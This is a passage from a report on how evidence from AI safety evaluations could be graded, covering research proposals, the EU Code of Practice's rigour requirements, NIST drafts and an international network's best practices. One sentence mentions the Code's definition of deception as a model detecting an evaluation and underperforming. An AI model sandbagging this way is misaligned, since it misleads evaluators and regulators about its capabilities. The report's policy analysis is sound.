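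Other researchers have proposed parts of such a system. Kaur lists the claims that a clean result supports at each sample size. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, suggests printing every claim next to the stronger one that the evidence doesn't support, such as "this benchmark rarely draws out harmful answers" beside "this model is safe for the public". *AgentStripes* (2026) rates AI agents on 40 capabilities and separately records the type of evidence behind each rating, with documentation at one level and code and test runs at higher ones. A strong safeguard that a developer has only described keeps its high rating but gets a weak evidence level. This resembles COSMIN's two-part output, but *AgentStripes* ranks individual pieces of evidence by type and doesn't judge how well someone ran a test.

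AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, gives a chatbot one overall grade to help people decide whether to release or buy it. Ghosh and colleagues set that grade by comparing the chatbot with the best accessible systems. The grade rates the chatbot rather than the strength of the evidence, so a chatbot could be graded "Excellent" on weak evidence.

### What official texts require

The EU's Code of Practice goes furthest. Companies can comply with the AI Act in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign the Code must evaluate their models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts.

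| Part of rigour | What it means | How a company might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is accurate in the test setting | Large enough samples, blinded annotators, keeping test data out of training |
| External validity | The result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test | A record of how the test differs from real conditions |
| Reproducibility | Others can get consistent results | Repetition by outsiders, or release of data and code to the AI Office |

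Internal validity covers most of GRADE's risk of bias and imprecision, and external validity is close to the absence of indirectness. The Code also addresses some problems that the rating instruments omit. It defines deception to include a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming. It requires companies to assess the most advanced versions of a model, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) adds that elicitation must be at least state of the art and match what likely attackers could do.

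These requirements set one standard, which an evaluation either meets or doesn't. The Code has no scale for rating the evidence for one claim as moderate and for another as very low, and no equivalent of GRADE's judgement on inconsistency between studies.

American guidance is voluntary and mostly about method. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to automated benchmarks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The Princeton researchers welcomed the guide's advice to qualify claims, but noted that it concentrates on what models can do and asked for more on how reliably they do it. In August, NIST released a second draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which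 gives organisations a four-stage method for designing assessments for their own purposes. Customised assessments may suit each organisation better, but they are harder to combine into one body of evidence.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, published its own best practices in July 2026. They cover automated tests but leave out three things a grader would need guidance on: red-teaming, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results.

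None of these texts grades evidence, but the EU's AI Office is in a good position to try, because it can ask companies that signed the Code for records that outside reviewers lack. It could start with a few narrow claims about refusals, because companies can count failures and later use will show whether the grades were right.
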